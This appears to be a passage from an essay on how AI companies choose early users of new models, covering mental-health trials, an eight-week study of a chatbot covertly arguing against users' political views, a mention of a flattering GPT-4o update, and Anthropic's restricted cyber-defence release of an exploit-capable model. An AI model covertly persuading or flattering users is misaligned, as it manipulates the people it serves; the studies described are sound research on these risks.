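A company could instead recruit people with a history of psychosis or mania. Under the same assumptions, a trial with 29 such people would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one whom the new version harms. The random trial would expose about as many vulnerable people, because its 43,000 users would include about 30 with such a history. The expected number harmed is about three in both trials.

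Oversampling mainly removes the need for the other 43,000 people. It also lets a clinician follow each participant and intervene early, whereas in the random trial nobody knows which 30 people to watch. Excluding vulnerable people from every trial would protect them only until general release, when hundreds of thousands of them would get a version untested on people like them.

The ethical problem is that the company would expose these people to the model because it thinks the model might harm them. Someone in a manic or psychotic episode may be unable to weigh that risk. Searching private conversations to find participants would make this worse, since people did not write to a chatbot to be screened for an experiment.

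The search would also produce many false positives. Suppose a detector recognizes 90 percent of the people with real signs and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among a million users, 700 of whom have real signs, it would correctly flag 630 and wrongly flag about 1,000. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so the true number of people at risk among 10,000 random users could be well below or above seven.

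Simulated conversations can test a new model without exposing anyone to it. OpenAI tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, chosen because they are likely to produce bad answers. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the models' answers or advised on the approach. The share of answers that met OpenAI's standards in these tests rose from 27 percent with the previous GPT-5 to 92 percent with the update, so the failure rate fell by almost 90 percent. OpenAI estimated that it fell by 65 percent in real use. The tests correctly predicted an improvement but were a poor guide to its size. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about which answers were acceptable.

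The company should still start with simulations, because they can help remove many faults before anyone is at risk. It could then invite people who are currently well enough to consent and have a clinician to support them. Meanwhile, it could keep other users who show signs of distress on a model it already understands. OpenAI has similarly sent sensitive conversations to safer models.

### Slow effects on opinion

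Some harms build up over weeks in people who are not especially vulnerable. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied one of them, chatbots quietly changing their users' opinions, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

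Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start. The group with only the ordinary chatbot shows how much opinions would have changed anyway, since eight weeks of news can also change minds. The researchers use the open conversation to check that their questions can detect a change of opinion.

Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A comparison between two groups of about 1,050 people each has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for earlier opinions would narrow it. By that rough calculation, the experiment is good evidence that the covert effect was small but can't show that there was any effect. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 would take about 13,600 people in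 each group, compared with 120 for an effect of 0.36.

A large AI company can easily find 13,600 users. It is harder to keep them on one model version for eight weeks, and a matching group on another, while engineers want to release improvements.

A small average effect could still matter. If a chatbot moved 1 percent of 100 million people to one side of a question, it would change a million opinions. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of the policy would partly cancel out in a national vote, whereas a model with a consistent bias would push everyone the same way.

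Tests with assigned conversations only measure how persuasive a model can be once someone is talking to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, because coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone to talk to it, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

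The timing of the measurement also matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A company that measured only on the day of the conversation would get a figure more than twice the effect that remained after a month.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the power measured in such studies has not appeared in the real world. The eight-week result supports this for covert persuasion on one policy. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot for advice on a subject every day, because their conversations may be closer to the open kind.

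### Giving defenders the model first

In 2026 Anthropic had a different reason for choosing the first users of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It wanted them to find defects in the world's software before attackers had a model that could do the same. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company had no plans to release it generally.

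| Date in 2026 | Who received access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| June 9 | The public, with Fable 5; existing Mythos users, with Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards on cybersecurity |
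| August 21 | Business customers, who got the results of Mythos 5's code scans but no direct access |
| October 6 | Security professionals who applied and qualified for one of three levels of access |
| November 30 | Verified security teams in the US public sector |

The first partners in Project Glasswing build or maintain software on which many others depend. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a more exact criterion for the second group, which is that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of these partners, an attack might affect more than 100 million people. The second group also added partners in power, water and healthcare, which were underrepresented in the first. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

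Anthropic reported that by late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. A bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

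Repairs were much slower than discovery. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and often depend on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Each serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, while Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an attack using an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. The defenders' lead margin has to cover repair and installation as well as discovery, and the model had sped up discovery most.

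The partners' work was a poor sample of general use. They mainly searched code for flaws, tested defenses and wrote patches. Months of this could reveal programming mistakes or unauthorized actions, but very little about how the model treats a lonely teenager or a person with mania. It also couldn't test Fable 5's safeguards, because Anthropic had lifted the relevant ones for defenders. The Ukrainian reactor's lead fuel assemblies left a similar gap, because they lacked the altered grids that later failed. Anthropic had partly allowed for its own gap by planning to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

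### Does restricted access favor large firms?

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes the first recipients as more than 40 of the world's biggest tech companies. They got free use of a model that was also the best available at programming, while smaller competitors had to wait. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits across the program and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

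The best defense of this choice is that it benefits many people besides the partners. A repaired operating system protects the small firms and households that use it, and admitting thousands of organizations at once would have made it harder to keep the model from attackers. Access also widened within months. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes a useful compromise in which customers receive the model's findings but cannot direct it. Security teams could apply for access themselves by October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

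This defense is convincing for the first few weeks, when speed mattered and a few suppliers could protect many people, but it gets weaker with time. Anthropic itself estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. A fair program would publish its criteria, limit early users to defensive work, and spend more on maintainers who lack the time to act on the reports they have.

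Governments can also decide who gets access. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that the company then got permission to restore Mythos to selected organizations. Both models later returned, but a defender who relies on one supplier's model can lose it suddenly.

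### Can users consent to being early?

Companies learn things from ordinary use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. OpenAI could not have estimated how many of its users show signs of mania without studying real conversations, and Velez and colleagues could not have learned from champion debaters how little a covert chatbot changes minds over eight weeks. This is the best argument for releasing a model to the public gradually, while the company can still change course.

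But a company can learn from ordinary use without experimenting on people who don't know about it. The people in the eight-week experiment were participants in a study, but someone in a random 5 percent of a chatbot's users may never learn they had a new version, as happened with the flattering update to GPT-4o. Accepting general terms of service is weak consent, because people can't weigh a risk nobody has described to them.

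Somebody has to use a new model first, and releasing it to everyone at once would expose more people with no better consent. This is a good reason to keep the first group small, but not to keep it uninformed. Users who know they have an experimental version may complain more, which could affect the results. A company can avoid this by telling users of both the old and new versions that they might have the new one, without revealing who does. It should also let people decline, although those who remain will be a less representative sample.

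Some disclosure has no such drawback. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users whenever a safeguard passes their request to an older model. It also announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks and reduce false alarms, and would not train new models on this data. Customers can then decide whether early access is worth the loss of privacy.

Users can't consent for everyone a model affects. An AI agent may email strangers, and a user's family may suffer from advice they never saw. To protect these people, the company has to limit what the model can do in the early stages, such as by requiring a person to approve each message.

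### Should everyone get it at once?

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone examine it without an invitation. Researchers can study languages and uses that the developer ignored, and they keep their access even if they publish findings that embarrass it. The UK institute's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 shows why this independence is valuable.

However, a fault can go unnoticed even when many people are able to look for it. Mythos Preview discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Both are open source, so anyone could have read the code. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem.

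Openly released weights can't be recalled if an examiner finds something serious. Open release is easier to defend when equally capable models are already public, because it gives attackers little they don't already have. If a model is the first to reach a dangerous capability, its developer can get much of the benefit of open release by giving many independent researchers access to a hosted copy and guaranteeing that they may publish what they find.
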